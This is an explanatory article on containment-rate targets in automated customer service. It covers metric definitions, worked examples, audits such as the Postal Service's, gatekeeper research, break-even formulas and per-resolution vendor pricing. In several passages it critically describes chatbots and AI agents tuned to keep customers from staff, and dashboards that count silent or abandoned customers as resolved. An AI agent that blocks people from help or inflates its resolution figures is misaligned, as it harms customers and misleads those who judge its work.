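# Containment-rate targets in automated customer service and the incentive to keep customers from reaching a human

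## What containment rate measures and why companies track it

Containment rate is the share of contacts begun in an automated channel, such as a phone menu or a chatbot, that end without reaching a person. Companies commonly use it to judge how well their automation works and how much money it saves. They first applied it to recorded phone menus, then to chatbots, and now also to AI agents, which carry out a task over several steps and can take actions such as issuing a refund.

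Customers who gave up count as contained, just like those who got the right answer. A company can therefore raise its containment rate either by solving more problems automatically or by making its staff harder to reach.

### One contact from start to finish

Callers to the US Postal Service's helpline first reach an interactive voice response (IVR) system, a phone menu with recorded or speech-driven prompts. According to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *1-800-ASK-USPS* (2021), the caller picks English or Spanish, hears current service alerts and chooses from a main menu. The system then either handles the request, for instance by reading out a parcel's location, or places the caller in a queue for a member of staff.

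A chatbot follows much the same course, without the wait. *Customer Service Operations* (2026), which draws on interviews with the support company BlackBeltHelp, describes how developers program a chatbot to make a limited number of attempts at a request. When the attempts run out, the customer goes to a human expert by cold transfer, a handover in which the customer must start again. (In a warm transfer the context travels too.)

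An escalation is the passing of a contact from the automated system to a person. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, the documentation for its chatbot-building tool Copilot Studio, lists as triggers an explicit request from the customer, a business rule (a bank might send any money transfer above $25,000 to staff) and repeated failure by the chatbot. ICMI's *IVR Myths Busted*, a trade article by an executive at a phone-menu vendor, sorts phone transfers the same way, with pressing zero as the request. The customer can also leave at any point before a person answers.

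### The measures and their formulas

Five rates describe how such contacts end.

- **Containment rate** = contacts that end without reaching a person ÷ contacts begun in the automated channel.
- **Escalation rate** = contacts that the system passes towards a person ÷ contacts begun in the automated channel.
- **Deflection rate** = expected contacts that never reach a person ÷ expected contacts.
- **Resolution rate** = contacts that end with the customer's problem solved ÷ all contacts.
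- **Repeat contact rate** = contacts after which the same customer returns about the same problem within a set period, often seven days ÷ all contacts.

Containment and escalation rates need not add up to 100%. A customer who asks for a person and then abandons the queue has been escalated without reaching anyone. According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio logs such a session as escalated.

Deflection also counts customers whom help pages or apps keep from starting a conversation, so its denominator includes contacts that never happened. My AskAI's *Containment vs deflection vs resolution* (2026), a vendor's guide, describes three ways to estimate that number: comparing volumes with an earlier period, counting people who read a help article and opened no request within 24 hours, and surveying customers. The results are not comparable. Many firms avoid the problem by using "deflection" as a synonym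 for containment, as Calabrio's *Demystifying chatbot containment rates with analytics* notes.

Resolution is what the customer cares about, but it is the hardest of these to observe, so repeat contact is an important check on it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, tracked repeat contacts as the "retrial rate". In one comparison, customers rated the AI agent's service lower than that of human staff but came back no more often. The study interprets this to mean that the AI agent's manner put customers off, while its answers worked about as well. A containment rate could not have shown whether customers disliked the agent's manner or its answers had failed.

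Published definitions often confuse containment with resolution. The glossary entry *Chatbot containment rate*, from the AI-agent vendor Decagon, first requires that the channel fully resolve the contact, but then counts as contained any session that "ends without a transfer request".

### One thousand contacts, counted several ways

In this invented example, 1,000 customers open a chat with a company in one week. The last column shows what the company would learn if it could ask every customer afterwards.

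| What happened | Contacts | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Customer left before typing anything | 50 | 0 |
| Customer confirmed that the answer worked | 250 | 250 |
| Customer got an answer and went silent | 350 | 250 |
| Customer replied that the answer did not help, then left | 50 | 0 |
| Customer asked for a person and gave up in the queue | 50 | 0 |
| A company rule sent the customer to a person | 70 | 65 |
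| Customer reached a person after asking, or after the chatbot failed | 180 | 155 |

Here are some of the rates that the company could report for that week.

| Way of counting | Sum | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Containment, by the formula above | 750 ÷ 1,000 | 75% |
| Treat those who gave up in the queue as transfers | 700 ÷ 1,000 | 70% |
| Do that, and drop those who never typed | 650 ÷ 950 | 68% |
| Start from 75% and credit rule-based transfers to the chatbot | 820 ÷ 1,000 | 82% |
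| Chatbot resolution, with silence as success | 600 ÷ 1,000 | 60% |
| Chatbot resolution, confirmed answers only | 250 ÷ 1,000 | 25% |
| Chatbot resolution in fact | 500 ÷ 1,000 | 50% |
| Resolution by anyone | 720 ÷ 1,000 | 72% |

Of the 750 contained contacts, 250 were unresolved contained contacts, one in three. Nothing in the containment rate reveals them.

All of these choices occur in practice. ICMI warns that vendors lift their figures by treating callers who hang up during the "please hold" message as satisfied. In the same article, it recommends subtracting rule-based transfers from the numerator of the transfer rate while keeping them in the total, the adjustment that produces 82% here. There is a case for this, since a fraud alert that goes straight to staff is not a failure of the menu, but the resulting rate no longer shows how many customers reached a person. *Distinguish Sense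 from Nonsense* (2023), a paper on chatbots, similarly counts only handovers that happen "for quality reasons".

The denominator also varies. *IVR/VRU Containment Rate*, from the benchmarking firm OpsDog, divides by all incoming calls. If another 250 customers had rung a direct line to staff that week, its formula would count them too, giving 750 ÷ 1,250, or 60%. The software company Intercom changed its own denominator on 24 November 2025, according to its *Reporting metrics & attributes*. It stopped counting conversations that never reached Fin, its AI agent, as conversations in which Fin was "involved". Fin's resolution rate is divided by the number of "involved" conversations, so the change would tend to raise the rate even if the service stayed the same.

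How the software counts customers who stop replying matters most, because so many contacts end that way. When a session with a generative AI chatbot in Copilot Studio times out, the software logs an implied resolution if no step was waiting for the customer's input, and an abandoned session if one was. A wrong but complete answer therefore counts as a resolution if the customer doesn't reply, while a sensible clarifying question counts as an abandoned session. Intercom likewise assumes a resolution when the customer leaves without complaining or asking for staff. Its deflection rate also includes customers who left after reacting negatively to the last answer.

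A containment rate can be far higher than a resolution rate. In *The AI resolution rate gap*, Jovanović (2026) sorted 29,003 conversations handled by Outlearn, the support-software vendor that published the piece. The AI agent closed 45.9% without human help, 5.7% went to a person, and in the remaining 48.4% the visitor stopped replying. Counting silence as success could raise the resolution rate to 94.3%, which is the containment rate because it includes every conversation not handed to a person. Outlearn competes with the firms it criticises, and a conversation closed by its software is not proof of a satisfied customer, but neither caveat changes the arithmetic. Jovanović also read the public pages of twelve other vendors. Ten published a resolution figure, between 60% and 98%, but only three of those defined the term and none gave a denominator.

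The best public record of a containment target comes from the Postal Service, which aimed to contain 80% of calls. Its rate rose from 62% in fiscal 2018 to 78% in the first eight months of fiscal 2021. The Inspector General found the figure overstated because it included everyone who hung up before reaching staff. In most contained calls, the caller hung up before the closing thank-you message, and the Postal Service had no measure of which of these callers had gotten what they wanted. In a 2020 survey, nearly four in ten respondents had not resolved their issue in the phone menu.

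People giving up doesn't explain the whole rise. Containment of parcel-tracking calls went from 48% to 72% after the Postal Service worked on that part of the menu, and the share of surveyed callers who were very or mostly satisfied rose from 44% to 57% in a year. The breakdown by call type is more informative than the total. "General inquiry" had the highest containment, at 93%, and made up nearly half of all calls. Every call has that label until the caller picks something else, so a person who hung up at the main menu would presumably be counted as a contained general inquiry. Calls that needed specialist help often had containment below 5%, which the auditors considered a good sign because those callers were reaching someone who could help.

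### From touch-tone menus to AI agents

Touch-tone menus were already more than a decade old when two inventors at Verizon, the US telephone company, filed for a patent in March 2002. Peterson and Suhm (2005), in *Apparatus and method for quantifying an automation benefit*, proposed to value a phone menu in saved staff time:

automation benefit = automation rate × staff time saved per task

They remarked that most call centres concentrated on minimising operating costs and that callers disliked the menus. Their automation rate was stricter than most later versions, though, because the analyst had to check the record of each call to confirm that the caller had completed the task in the menu. Calls where the caller hung up before finishing did not count as automated.

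Speech recognition then let callers describe a problem in their own words. Work on one such system, AT&T's How May I Help You, named the costs of two kinds of error. The "lost automation cost" of an unnecessary transfer is the cost of the staff time. The "system failure cost" of a call that the system keeps but mishandles is the revenue lost when irritated customers go elsewhere. *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System* (2011) treated the two costs as equal when it reported its results, whereas containment rate counts only transfers against the system.

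Text chatbots inherited the measure. In scripted chatbots, support specialists define each step of the conversation and the replies the chatbot can accept. Higgins, Widdows and colleagues (2021), in *Actionable Conversational Quality Indicators for Improving Task-Oriented Dialog Systems*, called containment or automation rate one of the most common industry measures and noted that researchers seldom analyse it. They explained that most research systems have no human staff to escalate to, so containment does not apply.

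AI agents built on language models can now take actions as well as answer questions. The production system in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) runs software tools during a support chat, and over four weeks it handled between 84.4% and 87.8% of work automatically on a daily average. Its developers measured quality separately, in a controlled comparison where domain experts found at least one consultation error in 9.3% of the new agent's interactions and 25.9% of the control's. These error rates are much better evidence of quality than the automation figure, and they matter more when a mistake can change a customer's account.

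### What a human contact costs, and how much companies automate

The Postal Service's auditors used payroll data to estimate the cost of a call. Staff time cost about $0.79 a minute and the average parcel-tracking call took 7 minutes 27 seconds, so each call cost about $5.91. The auditors put the incremental cost of a contained call at zero and calculated that the phone menu saved close to $69 million in fiscal 2020 on nearly 12 million tracking calls. This overstates the saving because it leaves out the cost of running the system and counts a saving for every caller who hung up without getting help. The Inspector General also conceded that staff calls may run long because the menu has taken the easy ones.

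Commercial estimates, which have less evidence behind them, also show automated service costing less than live service. Fluss (2017), in *IVR Optimization Improves Service and Reduces Costs*, estimated that a typical live call costs $3.00 to $6.50 and a phone-menu transaction costs $0.03 to $0.25 a minute. Sacra's investor-research note *AI support moves to per-resolution pricing* puts AI agents at $0.99 to $1.50 per resolution, compared with $10 to $15 for a case that a person handles.

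Public agencies also provide some of the firmest figures on adoption. Automated systems at the US Social Security Administration handled nearly 2.9 million calls a month in fiscal 2025, up from about 300,000 the year before, according to a Fox News report on *SSA's Telephone Metrics*, an audit by the agency's inspector general. About 25 million calls that year ended without service because callers disconnected, met a busy signal or missed a callback, and the agency left these calls out of its wait-time figures. The agency has since said that its phone menu handles nearly 40% of incoming calls, GovCIO Media reports. The IRS, the US tax agency, piloted live chat in 2017 and added automated chatbots in December 2021, according to *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by its inspector general, TIGTA.

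Figures for private companies are hard to reconcile. McKinsey's *Why IVR still matters in an AI world* reports that seven in ten companies have phone-menu containment of 30% or less, whereas Fluss says menus handle roughly 55% to 95% of calls. Different samples may explain some of the gap, and different definitions probably explain much more. The share of companies tracking case deflection rose from 36% in 2018 to 67% in 2022, according to Salesforce surveys cited by Calabrio.

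### Who uses the number

Executives use containment as a stand-in for labour cost. Higgins and colleagues quote a business case in which a 25% containment rate is worth more than $13 million over three years. An overall rate can mislead executives because it mixes easy transactions with hard ones. Fonolo, a call-centre software firm, separates containment from coverage, the range of transactions that customers can complete without staff. A system that gets better at handling balance checks raises containment without increasing coverage.

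Product teams use the rate to decide what to change. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* says a chatbot can increase containment by asking a clarifying question when it is unsure. The paper adds that the chatbot must also recognise requests outside its scope, or it will offer customers a choice of irrelevant answers.

An outsourced call centre may count abandoned calls by different rules from its client, according to Parloa's *How to calculate abandoned call rate (and reduce it)*, a vendor's guide to a related measure. The guide adds that the reported rate feeds both service contracts and board presentations. Containment depends on the same hang-ups, so the two parties need to agree on how to classify them before tying payments to the containment rate.

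Software vendors use containment rate to sell their products and sometimes to bill for them. Intercom and Help Scout both charge per resolution, so their rule for counting silent customers also determines what the client pays, as Jovanović observes. Some vendors have begun to market alternatives to containment. Nicole (2026) reports in *Conversation to Completion redefines contact center AI* that Zoom offers "conversation to completion" instead.

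Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people or systems are rewarded for moving it. A school judged on exam results, for example, can raise them by drilling pupils on past papers without teaching them much more of the subject. Containment rate is vulnerable to this because blocking a customer from reaching a human raises it as much as helping the customer does. Targets that reward answering the phone can have the same problem. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026), a watchdog inside the IRS, reported that phone staff had spent as much as 34% of their time in filing season waiting for calls while paper cases went unworked. It urged the agency to stop using its "Level of Service" phone measure as a benchmark.

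## Working out how many contacts should reach a person

A company that aims for 80% containment, as the US Postal Service did, has in effect decided that one caller in five should reach a person. The right share depends on what people are calling about, how often the automated system solves each kind of problem, and how much a failed attempt harms the caller and the company.

Researchers were studying this trade-off long before companies had chatbots. They use the term "gatekeeper" for a first-line worker or system that either handles a request or refers it to someone more expert and more expensive. For example, a family doctor treats some patients and sends others to a specialist.

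### When a gatekeeper should refer

*Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003) models a gatekeeper who diagnoses a customer's problem and then either tries to solve it or refers the customer to a specialist. The gatekeeper is less likely to solve more complex problems, so the firm does best if gatekeepers handle problems up to some level of complexity and refer the rest.

As a simplified example, suppose an attempt costs $2 and a specialist costs $10. A failed attempt brings the total to $12 because the specialist still has to do the work, so trying first is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 20%. The best referral rate is the share of customers whose problems have a lower chance of being solved than that, and it is zero only if there are no such problems.

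Only the gatekeeper knows how hard each problem was and how good they are at solving it, so the firm has to influence referrals through pay. A fee per customer encourages gatekeepers to pass on slow problems, and a penalty per referral encourages them to keep problems that are too hard for them. Shumsky and Pinker showed that a bonus based only on the referral rate does not always produce the best result, and that the firm may also need to pay for the number of customers served. Containment targets reward only a low referral rate, so the same objection applies to them.

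### How people respond to a penalty for transferring

A mid-sized US bank tried to influence when call-centre workers transferred calls by scoring them. *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021) reports that managers had noticed some workers transferring 3.8% of calls about online banking access and others 36.9%. In April 2018 they introduced a new productivity score that affected bonuses and shifts. According to a trade article by Hathaway (2022), every call started at 80 points, and workers could gain up to 20 for finishing well below the average time but lost 20 for transferring. A quick transfer could therefore score as much as a slow solution. The managers chose this scoring because they wanted workers to pass on long problems early and solve short ones themselves.

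The median transfer rate fell from 13.6% to 8.9% within six months. That doesn't show that 8.9% was a better rate, so the researchers ran experiments in which they could calculate the best choice.

In the first, 273 people recruited online played the part of a call-centre worker with limited time. The first attempt at a request took 10 units of time and succeeded half the time. If it failed, the player could either transfer the request or make a second attempt, which always succeeded but took longer. Each solved request earned 100 points. When the second attempt took 30 units, players who always transferred could expect 5 points per unit of time, and players who never transferred could expect 4. A penalty of 10 points per transfer lowered the expected points for those who always transferred to 4.5 per unit of time, so transferring was still the better choice.

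Players overreacted to the penalty. In two versions of the game where transferring paid 12.5% more than continuing, they transferred 65% of the time without a penalty and 55% with one. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the penalty reduced transfers by 14.4 percentage points when both choices paid equally. The gap shrank to two points when transferring was clearly better, so they thought players had fallen back on a mental shortcut when the calculation was hard. A second experiment varied the queue instead. Players transferred more when customers were waiting, as they should have, and showed no bias in either direction.

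These people were playing for about $4, so the 14.4 points are not a forecast for a call centre. But the direction fits what happened at the bank, where Hathaway and colleagues suspect that transfers may have fallen too far. They suggest showing workers how long the queue is, since people seem to handle that information well. Workload also affects real gatekeepers. In the maternity hospital that *Gatekeepers at Work* examined, busier midwives gave fewer epidurals to mothers with straightforward needs, and workload changed how often they referred mothers to a specialist.

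Bonuses don't influence software that decides on transfers, but the software also misses things that a worker would pick up in conversation. *Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, compares the two effects, using "soft information" to mean cues that only the person talking to the customer can get. If there is little soft information, software should make the decision when the distortion from the worker's incentives is larger than the standard deviation of that information. The paper also considers letting software screen customers before a worker sees them. This helps when workers refer too few customers but not when they refer too many, presumably because the software can send a customer straight to a specialist but can't stop a worker from doing so later.

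In that model, software has no distorted incentives of its own. The case for letting a chatbot decide is weaker when its developers have tuned it to raise containment, because that tuning distorts its incentives.

### The case for letting a chatbot go first

The best argument for automating first contact comes from *Customer Service Operations*, by the same three researchers who studied the bank. In their model, a live gatekeeper tries possible solutions in a set order. Each takes a known time and has a known chance of working. After each failure, the gatekeeper can try the next solution or make a warm or cold transfer to an expert.

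A warm transfer saves some of the expert's time but uses more of the gatekeeper's, who has to wait for an expert and explain the problem. It is the better kind of transfer for the firm when

profit per minute × extra minutes of the gatekeeper's time < saving in expert cost

The extra minutes depend on congestion, meaning whether an expert is free and whether another customer is waiting. Firms with low profit per minute should make warm transfers, and firms with high profit per minute should make cold ones and move on to the next customer. For an earlier version of the paper, *Operational Strategies for Customer Service*, Dada, Hathaway and Kagan surveyed 202 people and found that 72% would choose a warm transfer even if it might mean a longer wait. Respondents rated warm transfers 3.80 out of 5 and cold ones 2.53.

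The full solution is complicated, but simple rules come close to it. In more than 95% of randomly generated cases, the best policy was to transfer the customer after a number of attempts that depended only on congestion. In a version with a waiting room for six customers, transferring once the room was half full earned nearly as much as the best policy.

The model treats the chatbot as a second gatekeeper. The chatbot has no queue and its time costs almost nothing, so it uses all its attempts before transferring a customer. The firm chooses how much to spend on improving the chatbot, and each improvement costs more than the last. Customers know how well each channel performs and choose the chatbot, the live line or neither.

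The researchers solved twelve versions of this problem with different wages and chatbot costs. The most profitable design combined a chatbot with live gatekeepers in eight of them, used only a chatbot in three and used only people in one. They examined one version, with medium wages, more closely:

| Design | Profit per period |
|---|---|
| Three live gatekeepers who transfer after one failed attempt, no chatbot | 1.70 |
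| Chatbot with no live gatekeepers | 2.11 |
| Chatbot added, nothing else changed | 2.40 |
| Chatbot added, and the three gatekeepers stop transferring | 2.70 |
| Chatbot added, and two gatekeepers who never transfer | 2.82 |

Without a chatbot, the firm did best by transferring every customer whose problem wasn't solved on the first attempt. With a chatbot handling some of the requests, it did better by letting its staff resolve those problems themselves. Service from the live staff improved even though there were fewer of them. The chatbot solved only about 29% of the requests it received, so the argument doesn't depend on having an excellent one.

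But firms may not offer the better service. When wages are high and the chatbot costs the same, the most profitable design uses a single gatekeeper who makes a cold transfer after one failure. Even at medium wages, that cheaper design earns nearly as much as the best one. The result also requires that customers can choose the live line, the chatbot hands over everyone it fails to help, and the firm earns revenue only when it solves a request. A company that hides its phone number, scores its chatbot on containment and already has the customer's money meets none of these conditions.

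Customers are also warier of chatbots than waiting times alone would justify. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) offered people a choice between queueing for a person who would certainly solve the problem and starting at once with a chatbot that might fail and send them to a queue. Participants earned money for completing the request and sat through the waits. They chose the chatbot much less often than they would have if they had only wanted to save time.

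Much of this reluctance remained even when the screen didn't show which option was the chatbot. The researchers call it gatekeeper aversion and trace it to a dislike of uncertain waits and of handovers. Showing people the average total wait made them more willing to use the chatbot. So did being open about what it could do, at least when waits were short. The researchers also recommend giving customers faster access to a person after the chatbot fails them.

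### A break-even rule

A company can work out whether to try the chatbot first on a given type of request from six quantities:

- *b*, the cost of an attempt by the chatbot
- *h*, the cost of having a person handle the request
- *p*, the chance that the chatbot solves the problem
- *a*, the chance that the customer gives up after the chatbot fails
- *L*, the loss if the customer gives up
- *d*, the cost of the delay that a failed attempt causes

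Sending the customer straight to a person costs *h*. Trying the chatbot first always costs *b*. With probability 1 − *p* it fails, and the delay then costs *d*. After a failure, a share *a* of customers give up and lose *L*, while the rest go on to a person at cost *h*. Trying the chatbot first therefore pays when

*b* + (1 − *p*)[(1 − *a*)*h* + *aL* + *d*] < *h*

which is the same as

*p* > 1 − (*h* − *b*) ÷ [(1 − *a*)*h* + *aL* + *d*]

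Take some illustrative figures: $0.50 for the chatbot, $8 for a person, one customer in five giving up after a failure, a loss of $40 for each who does, and $2 for the delay. The term in square brackets, the cost of a failure, is $6.40 + $8 + $2 = $16.40. The chatbot should go first only where it solves more than about 54% of requests. (An AI agent that has to decide whether to ask a colleague for help faces a similar sum.)

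The customer may bear most of that $16.40. Suppose the firm bears only $5 of the $40 loss and none of the cost of delay. A failure then costs the firm $6.40 + $1 = $7.40, and trying the chatbot first is cheaper for it at every value of *p*. Even a chatbot that never solved anything would cost $7.90 per contact, 10 cents less than a person. The saving comes from the customers who give up, because each of them costs the firm $5 instead of $8. A firm saves money by making more people give up whenever losing a customer costs it less than serving them.

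The share of customers who give up matters as much as the chatbot's success rate. In the invented week of 1,000 chats described earlier, the chatbot attempted 880 requests, excluding customers who never typed anything and those whom a company rule sent to staff. It solved 500 of these, or 57%, which would be good enough if only 20% of the customers it failed gave up. But 200 of the 380 it failed, or 53%, never reached a person, some because they left with a wrong answer. With the other costs unchanged, this raises the break-even success rate to 72%.

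The rule assumes that staff always solve the problem. Allowing for their failures strengthens the case for trying the chatbot first. Among 400 people who described a recent contact with customer service, Kagan and colleagues found that live staff had resolved 79% to 87% of requests and chatbots 34% to 42%. (The two groups may have had different problems, and those chatbots were less capable than today's AI agents.) Suppose staff solve 83% of requests and each failure costs the same $40. If staff also solve 83% of the requests that the chatbot fails to resolve, the break-even point falls from 54% to 35%. If the chatbot only solves problems that staff would have solved too, it falls to 46%.

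### Success rates by type of request

Success rates vary so much by type of request that a company-wide average is a poor guide. The best-known breakdown, now several years old, comes from a survey of 497 customers by Gartner (2023), a research and advisory firm. Customers who had used a chatbot at some stage resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. Some of them may also have gotten help from staff, and Gartner's release doesn't give the number of respondents for each type. Regulators still use these figures for lack of better ones. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that New York City's consumer agency cited them in October 2026 when it proposed rules on automated customer service.

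The same survey found that customers were just 2% more likely to use a chatbot for a return or cancellation than for a billing dispute. They evidently didn't know which problems suited it. This fits poorly with the model in *Customer Service Operations*, where customers know how well each channel works, and it means that the company has to do much of the work of matching problems to channels.

In a later, broader survey, Gartner (2024) asked 5,728 customers in December 2023 about self-service in general. They reported fully resolving only 14% of their issues that way, and only 36% of those they considered "very simple".

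AI agents have improved greatly since then, though not evenly. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures* (2026) tested them on simulated complaints. They did best where the remedy was clear, such as replacing a product, correcting a delivery or disputing a charge. They did worse on continuing service problems, where they had to keep asking questions to find the right remedy. Disputed charges, which were among the more difficult issues in Gartner's survey, were among the easier ones in this test. A simulation can't show whether a company would let software reverse a real charge, but its results are a good reason to measure success rates again before relying on the 2023 figures.

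The break-even rule turns such rates into a containment rate. The example below uses the earlier costs, Gartner's two figures rounded to 60% and 20%, and an invented 90% for parcel tracking.

| Type of request | Share of contacts | Chatbot's success rate | Cost, chatbot first | Cost, person first | Share that should reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel tracking | 50% | 90% | $2.14 | $8.00 | 8% |
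| Return or cancellation | 30% | 60% | $7.06 | $8.00 | 32% |
| Billing dispute | 20% | 20% | $13.62 | $8.00 | 100% |

Billing disputes should go straight to a person, and the chatbot should try the rest first. About 34% of all contacts then reach a person, so the best containment rate is 66%. The rate could reach 100% only if the chatbot never failed or if every customer gave up when it did.

Sending billing disputes to the chatbot as well would raise containment to 74% but add $1.12 to the average cost of a contact, including customers' losses. A firm that bears only $5 of each $40 loss and none of the cost of delay would still save 32 cents per contact, and its dashboard would show an improvement.

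The firm may lose some of that saving later. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 people, only 27% of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. Someone whose billing dispute went badly with the chatbot may phone about their next parcel, which costs the firm $8 for a request the chatbot would probably have solved. In August 2026, Gartner (2026) advised companies not to make generative AI a compulsory first step for every issue.

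The best containment rate changes as the technology changes. If a better AI agent solved 60% of billing disputes, it would pass the break-even point, and the best rate in this example would rise from 66% to 80%.

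## How a containment target changes what people and software do

Once a company sets a containment target, everyone who works towards it benefits when a contact ends without reaching staff, whether or not the customer got help. An invented example shows how much this can matter even when the chatbot stays the same and only the route to a person changes.

### One chatbot, two designs

A company tries two designs on 1,000 contacts each. The chatbot solves 600 problems under each. Design A lets customers ask for a person at any point, and 300 of them reach staff while 100 give up. Design B hides that option, so only 120 reach staff and 280 give up. Staff solve 90% of the problems that reach them, at $8 per contact.

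| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the chatbot solves | 600 | 600 |
| Customers who reach staff | 300 | 120 |
| Problems staff solve | 270 | 108 |
| Customers who give up | 100 | 280 |
| Containment rate | 70% | 88% |
| Total problems solved | 870 | 708 |
| Cost of staff contacts | $2,400 | $960 |

Design B saves $1,440 but leaves 162 more customers with an unsolved problem, so the company saves $8.89 for each of them. (That is the $8 cost of a contact divided by the staff's 90% success rate.)

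If an unsolved problem costs the company more than $8.89, design B loses money. At the $40 loss per customer in the earlier break-even example, the extra failures cost $6,480, but customers may bear most of that cost. If the company bears only $5 of each $40, the extra failures cost it $810, and it still comes out $630 ahead with design B.

### Why effort moves to the measured task

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled a worker who divides limited attention between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, teachers who earn more when pupils do well in tests of basic skills may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Some may also cheat. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils test answers to improve her own performance rating.

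Pay therefore affects where people put their attention as well as how hard they work. Take two tasks, one that the employer can measure exactly and one that the employer can't measure at all. The best reward for the measured task is then

reward per unit = value of a unit of measured work − (value of a unit of unmeasured work × unmeasured work lost per extra unit of measured work)

Suppose a unit of measured work is worth $10 to the employer, a unit of unmeasured work is worth $15, and each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work. The best reward per unit of measured work is then $10 − $7.50 = $2.50. An employer who ignored the unmeasured work would pay $10. If each unit of measured work displaced a full unit of unmeasured work, the best reward would be −$5, so the employer should discourage the measured task. When the two tasks help each other, the best reward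 is higher than $10.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that if a job is worthless without its unmeasured part, the best contract pays no bonus. They used this to explain why homeowners seldom pay builders extra for finishing on time, even though delays are common. A builder trying to earn that bonus would neglect things like attention to detail and helpful advice.

Customer service departments can easily measure containment, but they have a hard time measuring whether the customer's problem was solved. If a week spent improving the automated answers raises containment by one point and a week spent making the phone number harder to find raises it by five, a team judged on containment has more reason to hide the number.

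The model assumes that the employer wants the unmeasured work done, which fits a company that loses money when customers give up. A company that bears only $5 of each $40 loss has less reason to object to design B, and better measurement alone wouldn't change that.

### What happened with handle-time targets

Call centres had similar trouble with average handle time, the average time staff spend on a contact. The software firm CallMiner writes in Call Centre Helper's *Why Containment Is the Wrong Metric in AI Voice Automation* that managers used to earn bonuses for low handle times. According to the article, which gives no data, staff responded by rushing customers, disconnecting complex calls and avoiding escalations.

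At one call centre, 7% of calls between January and October 1999 lasted less than ten seconds. The manager discovered that staff were hanging up on customers to get extra rest. After the call centre took steps to stop this, the share fell to 2% in November and December, and the average call lengthened from 185 to 200 seconds. Because the staff wanted rest, this doesn't prove that a handle-time target causes hang-ups, but the hang-ups would have made staff look better to anyone judging them by average handle time.

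Penalties for transfers also change what staff do. At the US bank described earlier, the median transfer rate fell by about a third within six months after managers began deducting points for transfers.

Containment failures can be harder to spot than dropped calls. A ten-second call stands out in the records, and a manager can trace it to one employee. A customer who gives up on a chatbot may leave the same record as one who got an answer, and a single design decision can affect every customer.

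### From the savings goal to the dashboard

To an executive with a savings goal, every contact that staff don't handle looks like money saved. The US Postal Service's 80% containment target is a documented case, though part of the rise in its containment rate came from a better parcel-tracking menu.

An executive can set the target too high by mistaking a correlation for a cause, which is one way Goodhart's law takes effect. Contacts that end with the chatbot cost less and may often be successful, but many of them go well because the problems are easy. An executive who overlooks this may conclude that more contacts should end with the chatbot, even though keeping them there doesn't make harder problems, such as billing disputes, easier to resolve.

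Once containment is high, raising it further can also stop improving service. While a company is still automating parcel tracking and password resets, containment and the number of problems solved can rise together. Once the chatbot handles the easy requests, most of the remaining contacts need a person. In the earlier example with three types of request, the company reached that point at 66% containment. Both of these mistakes are plausible, but the evidence for them here is arithmetic, not a documented decision by an executive.

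The executive's goal reaches the product team as a number on a dashboard. Zendesk, which sells customer-support software, tells clients that its "automated resolutions" dashboard helps them determine how well their bot is "deflecting customer support requests". A team judged on such a number benefits from any change that raises it, including one that makes customers leave.

Vendors themselves have published evidence that containment rates can mislead. *Why customer service leaders are sounding the alarm on containment rate* (Lazzaro, 2026), an article for the vendor Ada, cites a finding from another vendor, Simplr. Simplr found that in up to 20% of contained contacts, the customer left because the bot was unhelpful. The 20% is an upper limit, so the average may be lower.

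My AskAI's *What is Containment Rate?* (2026) reports rates of 26% for one client and 80% for another, with customer satisfaction scores of 85% and 86% respectively. My AskAI calls the rate "AI resolution", but it is a containment rate because it counts every conversation that doesn't go to a person. The client with the lower rate deliberately sends most of its customers to staff.

Any client can check the dashboard's resolution rate by reading the conversations. An Intercom customer posting as bosbeest (2025) did this in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. Over four weeks, Intercom's AI agent Fin took part in 40 conversations, and the software marked 16 of them as resolved by Fin. By bosbeest's count, Fin hadn't solved the problem in nine of those 16, which lowers the resolution rate from 40% to 17.5% (seven of 40). The post gives 12.5%, which doesn't match its own count. The tally covers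 only one small company.

Teams that test many versions and keep the one with the highest score can also overestimate their gains, because luck contributes to high scores. Suppose a team tries 20 wordings of a message on 500 contacts each, and all of them have a true containment rate of 70%. The best of the 20 will typically score about 74%, so the team would adopt it and report a four-point gain that doesn't exist. Larger trials reduce this error, but they don't help if containment is the wrong thing to measure.

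### Paying the vendor per resolution

Some vendors charge for each contact their AI agent resolves, instead of per user or per conversation. This is a form of outcome-based pricing. Futurum Group's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution* reports that 18.7% of enterprises in a survey of 830 decision-makers used outcome-based pricing for some of their software.

In *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, the vendor Sierra argues for outcome-based pricing. Sierra earns money only when its agent completes a task, and in most cases it charges nothing if the agent escalates to a human. The client saves money on each completed task, so it has a reason to send Sierra as many contacts as possible. "Our incentives are aligned," the company concludes. This pricing does give the vendor a stronger reason to make its software work than a flat fee would.

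How well it works for customers depends on what the contract counts as a resolution, and especially on whether a customer's silence counts. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* gives the terms for Fin within Intercom. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* gives Salesforce's definition for its Help Agent, which Martin obtained from Prasad Raje, a senior vice president there. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* gives different rules for different products.

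| Product | Fee | When silence counts as a resolution | What prevents the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | 24 hours after Fin's last answer | The customer asks for more help or for a person, or later returns to the same conversation |
| Salesforce Help Agent | $2 | After two hours by message or ten minutes by voice, if there were at least two turns | Explicitly negative feedback, or an escalation without positive feedback |
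| Zendesk messaging agents | Depends on plan | After 72 hours, if an AI model judges the response relevant | Help from staff |
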